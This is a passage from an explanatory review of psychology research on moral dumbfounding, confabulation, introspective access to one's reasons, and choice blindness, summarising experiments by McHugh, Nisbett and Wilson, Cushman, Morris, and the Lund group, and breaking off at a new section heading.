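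By the same logic, a student who ticks a box saying that norm violations are inherently wrong may not have condemned Julie and Mark on that ground. McHugh and colleagues therefore would credit someone with a principle only if the person mentioned it unprompted when explaining the verdict and applied it in other situations. To test whether people applied the harm principle elsewhere, they asked them whether boxing is wrong, whether contact sports such as rugby are wrong, and how they would rate two people doing something that could harm either of them.

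In three online experiments, participants judged the incest story, explained their verdict in writing and read counterarguments. They then had to choose one of three answers: there was nothing wrong, it was wrong but they couldn't think of a reason, or it was wrong and they could give a valid reason. The researchers counted only the second answer as dumbfounded. The table shows how many people chose it, first among all participants and then among those left after different exclusions.

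| Participants | Dumbfounded, everyone included | Leaving out all who endorsed either principle | Leaving out only those who also stated it unprompted | As before, but also requiring consistent use of the harm principle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 110 | 20 (18%) | 0 of 14 | 8 of 52 (15%) | not tested |
| 111 | 21 (19%) | 2 of 20 (10%) | 9 of 61 (15%) | 10 of 73 (14%) |
| 502 | 88 (18%) | 9 of 84 (11%) | 52 of 294 (18%) | 69 of 345 (20%) |

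With Royzman's exclusions applied, the results are closer to his own than the dispute suggests. In the largest experiment, nine people chose the dumbfounded answer although they had endorsed neither principle. They were 1.8% of all 502 participants, almost the same as Royzman's 1 in 53, but 11% of the participants who had endorsed neither principle. Much of the disagreement is therefore about whom to include in the denominator and how much it takes to count as having a reason.

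McHugh and colleagues have a good argument that Royzman's test overestimates how many people have reasons for their condemnation, because endorsing a principle is a poor guide to how someone judges a case. In each experiment, more than half of those who said there was nothing wrong with the incest had also endorsed one of the two principles, so they can hardly have been using it to condemn the act. When the researchers also required people to state the principle unprompted, they wrongly credited only 5% to 8% of this group with a reason for condemnation, down from 53% to 56%.

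But the stricter tests probably underestimate people. In the experiment with 111 participants, only one person consistently applied the principle that any activity that might hurt someone is wrong, because hardly anyone condemns boxing and rugby. Few people would accept so broad a principle, so this result doesn't show that people who mention harm to Julie and Mark are confused. They may hold narrower principles about particular kinds of harm, a possibility McHugh and colleagues allow. For example, they may think that trained athletes can accept the risk of a broken nose but siblings shouldn't risk damaging their family.

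Requiring people to state a reason unprompted is a reasonable way to test whether they can explain themselves, but using it to test whether they have a reason at all is circular, because it treats a reason they can't put into words as no reason.

McHugh and colleagues also doubt that social pressure explains dumbfounding. Their participants were alone at a computer, whereas Royzman reduced his four candidates to one through follow-up interviews in which someone pointed out people's inconsistencies. McHugh and colleagues are right that these interviews put pressure on people too, but a computer doesn't remove every pressure that an interviewer creates. Just before choosing, their participants read that Julie and Mark's behavior "did not harm anyone" and had to say how there could be anything wrong with it. Someone who had been thinking of harm could reasonably conclude, as Royzman's students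 had, that harm no longer counted as an answer.

### Other countries and other dilemmas

Until recently, all the published evidence came from Western participants. McHugh, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Just wrong?*, gave the computer task to Chinese students, Indian graduates, and a mixed group mainly from the Middle East and North Africa. The Chinese and Indian participants judged two taboo stories (Julie and Mark, and Jennifer) and two dilemmas that researchers usually expect people to reason about. The dilemmas were Heinz and one in which someone pushes a person off a bridge to stop a runaway trolley heading for five people.

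In the mixed group, the researchers replaced the taboo stories with two that seemed less likely to offend. In one, a man breaks his promise to his dying mother to visit her grave every week. In the other, a family cooks and eats its dog after a car kills it. The table shows the share of each group who said the act was wrong but couldn't think of a reason.

| Group | Heinz | Trolley | Incest or broken promise | Cannibalism or dog |
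|---|---|---|---|---|
| China (42 people) | 19% | 21% | 17% | 31% |
| India (181 people) | 11% | 26% | 18% | 24% |
| Mainly Middle East and North Africa (253 people) | 12% | 19% | 9% | 16% |

Another 123 Chinese students judged only the cannibalism story, and 38% gave the dumbfounded answer. About half of the Chinese and Indian participants who judged all four stories gave it at least once, as did 39% of the mixed group. Some people in the mixed group skipped stories, so its rates are slightly too low.

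By this measure, people outside the West can evidently be dumbfounded too. It is harder to say how common dumbfounding is in these countries, because the researchers recruited mostly through universities, and the Indian and mixed groups answered in English. Many people in the mixed group may also have been living abroad.

More surprisingly, McHugh and colleagues found no reliable difference, in either the Chinese or the Indian group, between how often participants gave the dumbfounded answer to the two taboo stories and to the two reasoning dilemmas. With each pair combined, that answer made up 24% of Chinese participants' responses to the taboo stories and 20% of those to the dilemmas. For Indian participants, the figures were 21% and 19%.

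This is a problem for the original interpretation, which depended on taboo acts being special. Haidt's group argued that the acts in the stories were harmless, so people who condemned them had no reasons, and something else must have produced the verdict. But pushing someone off a bridge kills them, which is an obvious reason not to do it. A quarter of the Indian participants still chose "It's wrong but I can't think of a reason", so choosing that answer doesn't show that there was no reason to be found. They may have meant that they couldn't think of a reason strong enough to outweigh the five lives.

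An intuitionist could answer that people condemn the push by intuition too. That may be true, and some psychologists who study the trolley dilemma believe it. But an intuitionist who gives this answer can no longer say that dumbfounding occurs because the reasons have been taken away. Dumbfounding also becomes less useful as evidence, since we would need some other way to tell whether a verdict came from an intuition.

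The averages can mislead because they combine two dilemmas that produced different results. In the Indian group, people were significantly less likely than expected to be dumbfounded by Heinz and more likely to be dumbfounded by the trolley. Among those who still condemned the act, 15% were dumbfounded by Heinz, compared with 34% by the trolley and 30% by each taboo story. Haidt's group may therefore have been right that people find Heinz easier to discuss, but wrong about the reason. The Chinese comparison also included only 42 people, too few to rule out a moderate difference. And the original contrast came from what people said in interviews, where McHugh's 2017 replication did find differences between stories.

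### Judging by learned categories

McHugh, McGann and colleagues (2021), in *Moral Judgment as Categorization (MJAC)*, propose an explanation that doesn't depend on the act being harmless. They think that people judge something wrong by putting it in a category, and that they learn to do this the same way they learn other categories. They compare this to the category "things to pack into a suitcase". People don't ordinarily think of a toothbrush this way, but someone who travels every week can fill a suitcase almost without thinking.

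According to this account, every time a person treats an act as wrong, they get better at recognizing such acts as wrong, even if they don't use the word or express disapproval. Suppose a colleague tells you something that another colleague said in confidence. You feel uncomfortable, change the subject, and decide not to trust this person with secrets. You have just practiced treating a betrayal of confidence as wrong, although you never consciously thought that it was. With enough practice, categorizing such acts as wrong becomes automatic. People can also learn a rule by thinking it through and then apply it until it becomes a habit, as Pizarro and Bloom had argued against Haidt.

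Taboo acts are then a special case, because people often condemn them but rarely explain why. In a typical conversation about incest, people express disgust and change the subject. In 2016, a committee of the Scottish Parliament took less than a minute to reject a petition to legalize incest between consenting adults, without debating its arguments. If an interviewer asks people to defend their verdict, they have few rehearsed answers.

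McHugh and colleagues point to similar difficulties outside morality. People who are sure whether an imaginary creature is a cat may struggle to explain why it is or isn't one. Difficulty giving reasons may therefore have nothing specifically to do with moral emotions.

McHugh and colleagues also suggest that what we call values are well-practiced generalizations. A child learns that hitting people is wrong and that kicking people is wrong, and eventually groups them together as causing harm to people. Adding harm to animals gives a still more general category. People can often state their values, which look like rules, but on this account they judge a new case by its context and its resemblance to earlier cases rather than by working out a verdict from those values.

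If this is right, a stated value can summarize someone's judgments well without having caused them. When Ana says that people should honor their country, she may be describing fairly well what many of her past judgments had in common. We could then use the principle to predict many of her judgments, but we should expect it to fail in unusual cases.

The theory covers many cases, but the evidence for it is less impressive. McHugh and colleagues count the 2023 results in its favor because it predicts that people in many cultures will sometimes be dumbfounded by many kinds of story. But if people lack reasons because they don't discuss taboos, they should also be dumbfounded more often by taboos than by dilemmas they discuss openly. The Indian results fit this prediction for the Heinz dilemma but not for the trolley dilemma. The theory can explain the trolley result too, since few people outside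 a philosophy class have discussed pushing someone off a bridge, but results provide little support for a theory that could fit either outcome. It would be more informative to compare people who have had to discuss incest at length, such as family lawyers, with people who haven't.

### Unable to say, or without a reason

Someone might also fail to give a reason because too much seems to be at stake. In *The causal cognition of wrong doing*, the anthropologists Astuti and Bloch (2015) report that people in the parts of Madagascar where they worked say incest makes crops fail, canoes overturn and children die, even if the couple didn't know they were related. When the anthropologists asked why incest has these effects, people gave many answers, none of which satisfied even the speakers.

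Astuti and Bloch think that incest is so hard to discuss there because it threatens kinship itself, and with it the roles and duties on which these communities depend. In their view, asking what would be wrong with incest amounts to asking what would be left if no rules held. They suggest that the American students may have faced something similar. Their evidence comes from long fieldwork and informal conversations, so it can't show how many students had such thoughts. But they do describe people who can't find words for something that matters enormously to them.

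The philosophers Kronqvist and Elgabsi (2023) attribute more of the participants' difficulty to the story. Participants have to think about a brother and sister while setting aside much of what being a brother and sister means, which leaves them "conceptually confounded rather than dumbfounded". On this view, a participant who says "I can't explain it" may be struggling to make sense of the question as much as to answer it.

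A more ordinary obstacle is that people don't always think of what they know when it would be useful. McHugh and colleagues describe an experiment in which participants had to confirm that basketballs float. They did so faster after reading that someone had used a basketball when a boat sank than after reading that a basketball was well worn. They knew in both cases that basketballs float, but only the first sentence brought it to mind. An interviewer who keeps insisting that nobody was harmed may likewise make it harder to think of the risk that Julie and Mark took.

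The rates measure how often people condemn an act, read or hear a rebuttal, and then admit that they can't give a reason. In McHugh's 2020 experiments, a little under one in five participants did this for the incest story, far below the 68% that Haidt's interviews seemed to imply but well above zero. The rates don't measure how often a judgment has no reason behind it, because some people who admit to having no reason may be relying on a doubt that they have stopped mentioning, or on a principle that they follow but can't state.

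The figure could also be too low, because people who give a reason may have found it only after judging. McHugh and colleagues suspect this is common, and take the low rates of dumbfounding as a sign that most people are good at rationalizing. But the rates would also be low if most people knew why they condemned the act, and we can't tell which explanation is right from an experiment that only records whether someone can give a reason.

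## Confabulation: how well people can report why they judged or chose

To check whether people explain their choices correctly, researchers need independent evidence of what caused those choices. They can change one detail of a situation, see whether people choose differently, and then ask them what influenced their choice. In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) reviewed experiments of this kind and added several of their own. They concluded that people may have little or no direct access to the mental processes behind their judgments and choices.

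People still answer fluently when asked for their reasons. Nisbett and Wilson proposed that they do this by applying causal theories, which are beliefs, often shared across a culture, about what usually causes what. If a woman says she enjoyed a party because she liked the people, she may have asked herself why people generally enjoy parties, then quickly checked that the people she most dislikes weren't there. This could feel to her like observing her own mind, although almost anyone could have suggested the same reason.

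Nisbett and Wilson accepted that people know better than any observer what they are paying attention to, what they feel and what they plan to do. They doubted only that people can observe how one of these leads to another. Ana could know that the flag story upsets her and still have to guess what about it upsets her.

In the best-known demonstration, shoppers looked at four pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row and said which was the best quality. The pairs were identical. Of the 52 shoppers, 12% chose the pair on the far left, 17% the next one, 31% the third and 40% the pair on the far right, according to Wilson and Nisbett's fuller 1978 account. No shopper mentioned position when explaining the choice, and when the interviewer asked whether it had mattered, nearly all said it had not.

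In another experiment, students learned pairs of words such as "ocean-moon" and later had to name, for example, a detergent. Learning the pairs raised the share of students who gave the expected answers (here, Tide) from 10% to 20%. The students remembered the pairs but hardly ever gave them as a reason. They said, for instance, that Tide was the best-known detergent or that their mothers used it. Some of them were probably right, because about half of those who gave the expected answer would have given it anyway. Nisbett and Wilson also acknowledged that the influences they studied may often have been only part of the cause.

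A third experiment suggests that people can get cause and effect backwards. Students watched an interview with a teacher who had a European accent and behaved either warmly or coldly. Most who saw the cold version found his accent, appearance and mannerisms irritating, and said these had made them like him less. The accent was the same in both versions, but most students who saw the warm version found it attractive.

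Nisbett and Bellows tested more directly whether people rely on causal theories to explain their judgments. They asked women to read a job applicant's file and rate her on four qualities. Five details varied between files, including whether the applicant had excellent grades, was attractive, or had spilled coffee on the interviewer's desk. The women then said how much each detail had affected each rating. Other people, who never saw a file, guessed how such details would affect their ratings.

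For ratings of intelligence, the women's reports correlated 0.94 with the actual effects of the details, and the outsiders' guesses correlated 0.98. For likability, sympathy and flexibility, the women's correlations were between −0.31 and 0.14, and the outsiders did no better. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that both groups had used the same theories. The culture has a clear rule that good grades are a sign of intelligence, and the theories were right about that quality but wrong about the other three.

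These findings don't show how often people are wrong about their reasons in everyday life. Nisbett and Wilson said they had chosen situations in which they expected people to make mistakes, although they admitted that their own predictions about what would influence people were no better than the participants' reports.

### Split-brain patients

The neuroscientist Michael Gazzaniga found vivid examples of confabulation in patients whose surgeons had cut the main bundle of nerve fibers between the two halves of the brain to treat severe epilepsy. In most people, the left half controls speech and the right hand, and receives what the person sees to the right of center. The right half controls the left hand and receives what the person sees to the left.

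Gazzaniga and Joseph LeDoux showed one patient a chicken claw on the right and a snowy scene on the left, then asked him to point to related pictures. His right hand pointed to a chicken and his left hand to a shovel. Asked why, he said that the claw went with the chicken and that you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed. The half of his brain that controls speech had received no information about the snow, so he couldn't report why his left hand had chosen the shovel, but he gave a sensible explanation anyway and apparently believed it.

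Gazzaniga took such cases to show that the left half of everyone's brain contains an "interpreter", a system that makes sense of the person's behavior whatever caused it. But the surgeons had cut the route by which information about the snow would normally have reached speech. The case shows that a person can explain an action fluently without knowing its cause, but not how often people with intact brains do this. These patients were also very few, and they had severe epilepsy before their operations. It is similarly hard to generalize from people who invent accounts of their day after brain damage has destroyed their memory of it, since healthy people usually remember what they did.

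### Moral principles that people can and can't state

Cushman, Young and Hauser (2006), in *The Role of Conscious Reasoning and Intuition in Moral Judgment*, studied moral judgments by changing one feature of a story at a time, with 332 people on a public website. In one story, Evan pulls a lever that drops a man off a footbridge in front of a runaway boxcar, so that the man's body slows it and saves five people. Three other stories each differed from Evan's in one way:

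- Jeff fails to pull a lever that would stop the man from falling.
- Dennis diverts the boxcar onto a side track to save the five, which drops the man in front of it as a side effect.
- Frank pushes the man off the bridge with his hands.

On average, people judged harm by action worse than harm by omission, harm as a means worse than harm as a side effect, and harm by physical contact worse than harm without it. The researchers tested each of these three principles with six pairs of stories, and the difference was statistically significant in 17 of the 18 pairs.

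The researchers then showed people pairs of stories they had judged differently, reminded them which act they had found more permissible, and asked them to justify the difference in their judgments. A justification counted as sufficient if it mentioned a difference between the stories that could account for the two verdicts. People didn't have to say why the difference between the stories mattered, so this was an easier test than the dumbfounding interviews. The table shows what the 526 justifications contained. Some fell into more than one category.

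| Content of the justification | Action or omission | Means or side effect | Contact or no contact |
|---|---|---|---|
| A sufficient difference | 81% | 32% | 60% |
| A principle that didn't fit the person's verdicts | 6% | 16% | 10% |
| Uncertainty about how to justify them | 5% | 22% | 4% |
| Denial that the stories differed morally | 2% | 17% | 13% |
| Facts not in the story, or a claim to have answered by mistake | 10% | 29% | 32% |

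The last row may contain confabulations. Some people assumed, for instance, that a harm wouldn't happen when the story said it would, and others said they had clicked the wrong button. People should click the wrong button equally often whichever principle a pair of stories tests, but these explanations followed 9% of the pairs about means or contact and only 5% of the pairs about action. Cushman and colleagues concluded that people made up some of these explanations because they couldn't justify their verdicts.

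This is reasonable, but it doesn't identify which explanations were false. If a distinction has little effect on verdicts, more of the people whose answers fit it will have answered that way by chance, and they would be right to call their answers a slip. The differences between the three principles remained after the researchers controlled for effect size, though they had only 18 pairs of stories.

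People often recognized that physical contact had affected them, but then rejected it as a reason. One participant admitted being fooled because pulling a line seemed more passive than pushing a man, and added that this view "is hard to justify now". If we had asked these people beforehand to list their moral principles, probably few would have mentioned contact, and we would have mispredicted some of their verdicts by relying on their lists. But adding contact to the lists would have meant including a principle that some of them disown.

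The 81% doesn't show that people consciously applied the principle about actions when they judged, because they could have worked it out when they saw the two stories side by side. Cushman and colleagues say their method is better at ruling out conscious reasoning than at confirming it. The 32% can also be interpreted in more than one way. Cushman and Young (2011) hypothesized that all three distinctions first affect people's views about what someone caused or intended, and that people base their moral judgments on those views. If so, people may struggle to state a moral rule about means and side effects because they never used one.

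Professional philosophers do know this rule, which they call the doctrine of double effect. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, tested whether philosophers' support for it was stable. The philosophers judged two cases. In one, someone saves five people from a runaway boxcar by switching it onto a side track, where it kills one person. In the other, someone saves the five by pushing a man in front of the boxcar. Those who read about the push first tended to judge the two acts alike, while those who read about the switch first were more likely to condemn only the push.

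At the end, the researchers asked whether killing one person as a means of saving several is better than, worse than or the same as killing one as a side effect. Among philosophers, 62% of those who had read about the switch first said it was worse, compared with 46% of those who had read about the push first. The gap was larger when the researchers also arranged a second pair of stories, about moral luck, to encourage either different or equal verdicts. In one arrangement 70% said it was worse, and in the other 28% did. Even among people with a doctorate in philosophy who specialized or claimed competence in ethics, the figures were 62% and 29%.

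So the order of the stories influenced philosophers' verdicts, and many of them then seem to have endorsed whichever principle fitted those verdicts. Non-philosophers' answers about the principle didn't depend on the order, perhaps because they didn't connect the principle with the stories. Expertise may have made people better at finding a principle for their verdicts without making the verdicts more stable. In the later *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise, and Reflection*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015) made philosophers wait and encouraged them to consider different versions of the case, but this did not reduce the effects of order or wording.

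Philosophers often revise their principles to fit their verdicts about cases, and many regard this as good method. Choosing a principle afterwards can therefore be defended, but the order in which someone reads two stories is no evidence for a principle. Schwitzgebel has called the results for the principle about actions and omissions messy. Nobody asked the philosophers why they endorsed the doctrine, so the experiment shows rationalization more clearly than confabulation. It is also unusual in showing that something as trivial as question order can change a stated value, not just the reason someone gives for a verdict.

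### Did the researchers ask the right questions?

In 1978, the psychologists Eliot Smith and Frederick Miller objected that Nisbett and Wilson had never defined the mental processes that people supposedly can't report. They also argued that the stockings' position probably didn't directly cause shoppers' choices. *Unconscious influences on decision making* (Newell and Shanks, 2014) develops this second argument. Shoppers usually looked at the stockings from left to right. If they compared each pair with the one before and preferred the new pair when it seemed no worse, they would end up choosing the last pair on the right, because the stockings were identical.

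A shopper who used this rule could truthfully say that she chose by quality and that position played no part in her thinking. Newell and Shanks compare her to someone who views apartments on four successive days and takes the one she saw on Thursday. It would be odd to say that the day of the week had unconsciously influenced that choice. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) makes the related objection that researchers have confused the decision process, which introspection is supposed to reveal, with the causes of that process.

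This argument defends the shoppers' honesty better than their accuracy. Nobody asked them how they had compared the stockings, so we don't know that they used this rule or could have described it. They still believed that one pair was better than three identical ones, and didn't realize that their way of comparing favored the last pair. A shopper's answer may be a good guide to what she was thinking about, but not to whether she would choose the same pair if the stockings were arranged differently.

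Similarly, a philosopher who says it is wrong to use a man as a means may be correctly reporting the principle she now has in mind, even if she wouldn't have accepted it after reading the stories in the other order.

Newell and Shanks propose four requirements for a fair test of whether people are aware of an influence:

- The answers should not depend on irrelevant pressures, such as a wish to look sensible.
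- The questions should concern the information that people actually used.
- The researcher should ask during the decision or very soon afterwards.
- People should have the same cues available when they explain a decision as when they made it.

Many of the famous demonstrations fail at least one of these. Adair and Spinner argued in *Subjects' access to cognitive processes* (1981) that Nisbett and Wilson's results could reflect what participants thought the experimenter wanted to hear. Nisbett and Wilson had acknowledged that the shoppers might have denied the effect of position to avoid looking foolish.

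The comparison with outsiders has problems too. Nisbett and Bellows correlated average reports with average effects across only five details. Averages also can't show whether an individual woman knew what had affected her own ratings. Smith and Miller reanalyzed the experiment and found clear evidence that participants had some access to what influenced their judgments. Newell and Shanks cite several later experiments in which people explained their own behavior better than observers could.

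*Preliminary Comments Designed to Suspend* presents Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon as the main opponents of Nisbett and Wilson. Ericsson and Simon thought that people can accurately say what is passing through their minds while they work on a task, for example by thinking aloud as they do a sum, and can recall those thoughts fairly well just after a short task. They thought reports become less reliable when a researcher asks people to explain why they did something, or to generalize about how they usually do it, because people then have to infer things that may never have been in their thoughts.

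Ericsson and Simon's defense of verbal reports is compatible with much of what Nisbett and Wilson found, since Nisbett and Wilson mostly asked people about causes after the event. Nisbett and Wilson also acknowledged that they hadn't tested whether people could do better with training, or if told in advance to watch their own thinking. But a request for moral reasons is usually a request for an explanation, so the defense gives only limited support to the reasons people offer for their verdicts.

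### People who knew what had mattered to them

Newer experiments have estimated what influenced each person's choices and compared this with that person's own report. Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, ran five such experiments with 1,144 people in the United States. In three of them, people made 100 choices between two homes to rent or two movies to watch. A table described each option by nine features, such as a home's size and the traffic nearby, or a movie's plot and dialogue.

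The researchers used each person's choices to estimate a weight for every feature, meaning how strongly it affected what that person chose. They then compared these weights with the ones people reported afterwards. The average correlation was 0.80 and 0.86 in the two experiments on homes and 0.57 in the one on movies. About half of the people choosing homes had used only one feature, so they just had to name it. Without the people who used a single feature, the averages were still 0.75, 0.82 and 0.52.

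People were less accurate about how they had combined the features. The researchers described three shortcuts, such as considering which home was bigger but not by how much, and asked people whether they had used each one. In the home experiments, 35% and 36% of people answered correctly about all three, and in the movie experiment 47% did. About 17% would have done so by guessing.

To test whether people had only inferred their weights from their own choices, Morris and colleagues showed all of one person's choices to an observer and paid the observer for accuracy. The observers' average correlation was about 0.63 for homes and 0.32 for movies, well below what the choosers achieved without being paid for accuracy. In these choices, people knew more about themselves than an informed outsider could work out, which we would not expect from Nisbett and Wilson's theory.

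The advantage might come from what people already know about themselves rather than from introspection. Someone may already know, from years of apartment hunting, that she hates small homes. Morris and colleagues think this is unlikely to be the full explanation, because people with more experience of such choices were no more accurate, but they don't rule it out. The distinction matters little for learning what a person values, because her statement is informative whether she noticed her preference while choosing or remembered it.

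The correlation was higher than specialists expected. The researchers described the home experiments to 147 decision scientists, who predicted an average correlation of 0.44. Only three predicted 0.80, and nobody predicted more. But their average prediction about the shortcuts, 36%, was almost exactly right.

However, the task made it fairly easy for people to report accurately. Every feature was in plain view and was an obvious reason to want a home or a movie, and the researchers told people at the start to pay attention to how they chose. The researchers didn't test whether people noticed influences outside the table, such as which option they saw first. They also warn that people may be less accurate about choices involving other people, where they may not know their own biases or may not want to admit them.

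Research on professionals shows how much the method of asking matters. Newell and Shanks describe a study in which 13 stockbrokers stated how much weight they gave to different factors. These weights had a correlation of only 0.34 with the weights estimated from their decisions. Harries and colleagues instead tested whether doctors could recognize their own weights. The doctors had said whether they would prescribe drugs, such as ones to lower cholesterol, for 130 imaginary patients. Ten months later, each doctor saw 12 charts of weights, one estimated from their own decisions and 11 from colleagues' decisions, and picked the three they thought were most like their own. Doctors included their own chart 48% of the time, compared with 25% by chance, so they evidently knew something about their own judgments.

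### When to believe an explanation

Nisbett and Wilson expected people's explanations to be accurate when the real cause is easy to notice and is something people would expect to have that effect, and when there are few other plausible causes. If a stranger walks up and hits you, for example, you'll know why you dislike him. Home features listed in a table meet the first two conditions, so Morris's results fit this part of their account, even though the comparison with observers doesn't.

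Nisbett and Wilson expected people's explanations to be least accurate when the real influence seems too trivial or irrelevant to count as a reason, such as the order of two stories or the position of an object on a table. They also expected people to overlook the influence of things that didn't happen. For example, a woman may get the sense that a colleague dislikes her because he never says anything friendly, but attribute that impression to a remark he did make. They thought explanations would become less accurate after a delay, since people forget what was present and fill the gap with a more conventional explanation.

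Ordinary experience often doesn't correct these mistakes. Nisbett and Wilson describe insomniacs who blame stress for their sleeplessness and overlook an overheated room. They can always find some stress to confirm the theory, and if they sleep well during a stressful week, they can attribute that to exhaustion.

We also can't easily tell whose explanations to trust. In Morris's experiments, people's accuracy ranged from nearly perfect to worse than chance, and none of the measured traits reliably predicted it, including how much self-insight people thought they had. Fluency is a poor guide too, since people can fluently explain choices they didn't make when an experimenter secretly switches what they chose.

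People can be right about one influence on their moral judgment and wrong about another. If Ana said it mattered to her that the woman cut up a flag and not an old sheet, she would probably be right, because the flag is conspicuous and an obvious thing to object to. She would be much less likely to know whether the story she had read just before made her judge the woman more harshly.

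## Choice blindness: defending choices and opinions one did not give

Most experiments on confabulation show only that a group's explanations were wrong on average, not whose were false. Psychologists at Lund University in Sweden found a way to be sure in individual cases, by using a card trick to get people to explain choices they had not made. Hall, Johansson and colleagues (2006) presented this method in *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know* as a way to continue the work Nisbett and Wilson had begun.

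### Faces, jam and tea

*Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome in a simple decision task* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2005) reports the first experiment, which had 120 participants. The experimenter held up photographs of two women, and the participant pointed to the one they found more attractive. The experimenter then laid the photographs face down and slid one across the table. The participant picked it up and explained the choice while looking at it.

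Each participant saw 15 pairs of photographs. In three of them, the experimenter had hidden a card showing the other face behind each photograph. After the participant chose, the experimenter slid over the hidden card, which showed the woman the participant had turned down. For comparison, participants also explained three choices that nobody had switched.

Participants noticed only 46 of the 354 switches (13%) at once. Some had two seconds to look at each pair, some had five, and some had as long as they liked. People with unlimited time noticed more, but they caught no more than 27% even when the two faces looked quite different. Adding the switches that people said only in later interviews they had noticed raised the overall figure to at most 26%. The researchers consider even that too high, because someone who catches one switch becomes suspicious and watches for the next.

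Raters who didn't know which choices had been switched found hardly any difference between explanations of switched and unswitched choices. People explaining a switched choice spoke for about as long, with as much detail, feeling and certainty, and were no more likely to have nothing to say. They questioned their own choice somewhat more often, but only in 5% of the explanations.

Some explanations were certainly false. A participant who had chosen a blonde woman might say he had picked her for her dark hair, although only the other woman had dark hair. Other participants described the face they had really chosen, saying, for instance, that they liked the woman's smile while holding a picture of a solemn woman.

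Johansson and colleagues suggested that, on a radical reading, the similarity casts doubt on the ordinary explanations too, since people may be confabulating even when they explain a choice they did make. But the participants were looking at a photograph while they talked, and most people can find something attractive in a face if asked. The similarity does suggest that people take their reasons partly from what they are looking at. It doesn't show that those reasons are wrong when people are looking at the face they chose, because its dark hair may well have been what attracted them. Morris and colleagues' experiments on homes and movies are better evidence of how well people can explain their real choices, and in those experiments people knew fairly well what had influenced them.

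In *Magic at the marketplace* (2010), the Lund group tested choice blindness in a supermarket, where shoppers tasted jams and smelled teas. Shoppers often failed to notice that the sample they were praising was the one they had rejected, and those who missed the switch were no less confident in their choice. *Choice blindness in financial decision making* (McLaughlin and Somerville, 2013) reports that only 20% to 35% of participants in earlier studies had detected the switches.

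### Moral opinions

People may like one face or jam only slightly better than another and have little reason to remember which, but one would expect them to know their moral opinions better. Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, tested this with 160 people they approached in a park. Participants rated 12 statements from 1 ("completely disagree") to 9 ("completely agree"). About half rated general principles, such as whether an action that might harm the innocent can ever be permissible. The others rated statements about issues then in the Swedish news, such as whether the government should monitor e-mail to fight terrorism.

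The researchers had glued a slip of paper with some of the statements onto the first page of the form. When participants folded that page behind the clipboard, the slip stuck to the back of the clipboard and came off the page, uncovering statements with the opposite meaning but leaving the ratings in place. A person who had completely agreed that the government should be forbidden to monitor e-mail now seemed to have completely agreed that it should be permitted to. The experimenter asked participants to read out three of their answers, two of them reversed. The experimenter also restated each answer ("so you do agree that...?") and asked them to explain it.

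Participants corrected 34% of the reversed principles and 49% of the reversed news issues on the spot. The figures rise to 44% and 50% when they include people who said afterwards that something had felt wrong. These detection rates were higher than those for faces, but 69% of participants still accepted at least one of their two reversed answers. Those who objected nearly always blamed themselves, saying they must have misread the statement or marked the wrong end of the scale.

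Three raters then read what participants had said, without knowing their original answers. All three agreed that 53% of the participants had argued for the opposite of their own earlier view at least once. People also argued mildly when the false answer showed mild agreement and strongly when it showed complete agreement. The strength of their arguments matched the false answers at least as closely as it matched unaltered ones, with correlations of 0.71 and 0.59 respectively.

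People were more likely to notice the reversal of a strong opinion than of a moderate one, especially on current issues. This may be partly because the trick moved strong answers further, turning a 1 into a 9 but a 4 only into a 6. But even when participants had chosen an end of the scale, they missed 31% of the reversals. People who described their moral opinions as strong in general were no better at noticing. Being politically active did seem to help with statements about current issues.

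The results fit the social intuitionist model less well than they might seem to. Hall and colleagues acknowledge that people who argue for a view they rejected minutes earlier seem to be finding their reasons afterwards, as Haidt proposed. But if a gut feeling had produced the first answer, the reversed statement should have felt wrong, and for many people it apparently didn't. Haidt could reply that such feelings respond more to vivid acts, like a brother and sister having sex, than to sentences about public policy. That would defend the model, but it would then explain less about the opinions people give in surveys.

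### Voters before an election

In the last weeks before Sweden's 2010 election, the group tried the same thing with voters (Hall, Strandberg and colleagues, 2013, *How the Polls Can Be Both Spot On and Dead Wrong*). Participants marked on a 100-millimeter line which of two coalitions they intended to vote for and how certain they were. They then said how far they agreed with 12 proposals on which the coalitions disagreed, such as raising the gasoline tax. Meanwhile, for 113 of them, the experimenter secretly filled in a second set of answers that favored the other side and stuck it over their own. Another 47 people kept their own answers.

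The experimenter changed about seven answers per person and asked for reasons for about four of them. Participants corrected 22% of the changed answers they had to explain, and 47% of participants corrected none. The experimenter then added up the answers with each participant. For 92% of participants, the total favored the coalition they had not been leaning towards, and all of them accepted it as their own. This figure is less remarkable than it looks because, as the researchers point out, anyone who accepts the individual answers has to accept the sum.

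Participants then marked their voting intention again. On average, it had moved 15.9 millimeters towards the false result, compared with 1.7 millimeters towards the real result among people who had kept their own answers. The researchers report that 48% were willing to consider changing sides, but that figure includes 12% who were undecided both before and after, and 6% who went from undecided to decided. Only 29% gave up an initial preference, 10% by switching coalitions and 19% by becoming undecided. The researchers revealed the trick immediately afterwards, so nobody knows whether these changes would have lasted until election day.

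As in the moral survey, people who felt sure of their views in general were just as likely to miss a switch as people who didn't. Bigger changes were no easier to notice here, though in the moral survey people had noticed more of the reversals that moved their answers furthest. However, people whose voting intention stayed the same had started out with firmer intentions.

About half of the people whom the false result didn't sway said they had ignored it because of their ideological identity or their past votes. Some were relieved to learn about the trick ("pheeew... I'm not a social democrat after all!"). These people had missed switches like everyone else, and may have been confused about their views on the gasoline tax, but they had other grounds for knowing which side they supported.

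The shift in voting intentions may also depend on the country or the set-up. Rieznik, Moscovich and colleagues (2017), in *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions*, switched people's answers to political statements in Argentina, both in person and online, and found no change in how they intended to vote. They could tell which answers were easy to manipulate and which were very hard from how strongly people agreed and how confident they were. People were less confident about switched answers than about their real ones even when they hadn't noticed the switch, so they seem to have kept some trace of their original opinion.

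### Attitudes that stay changed

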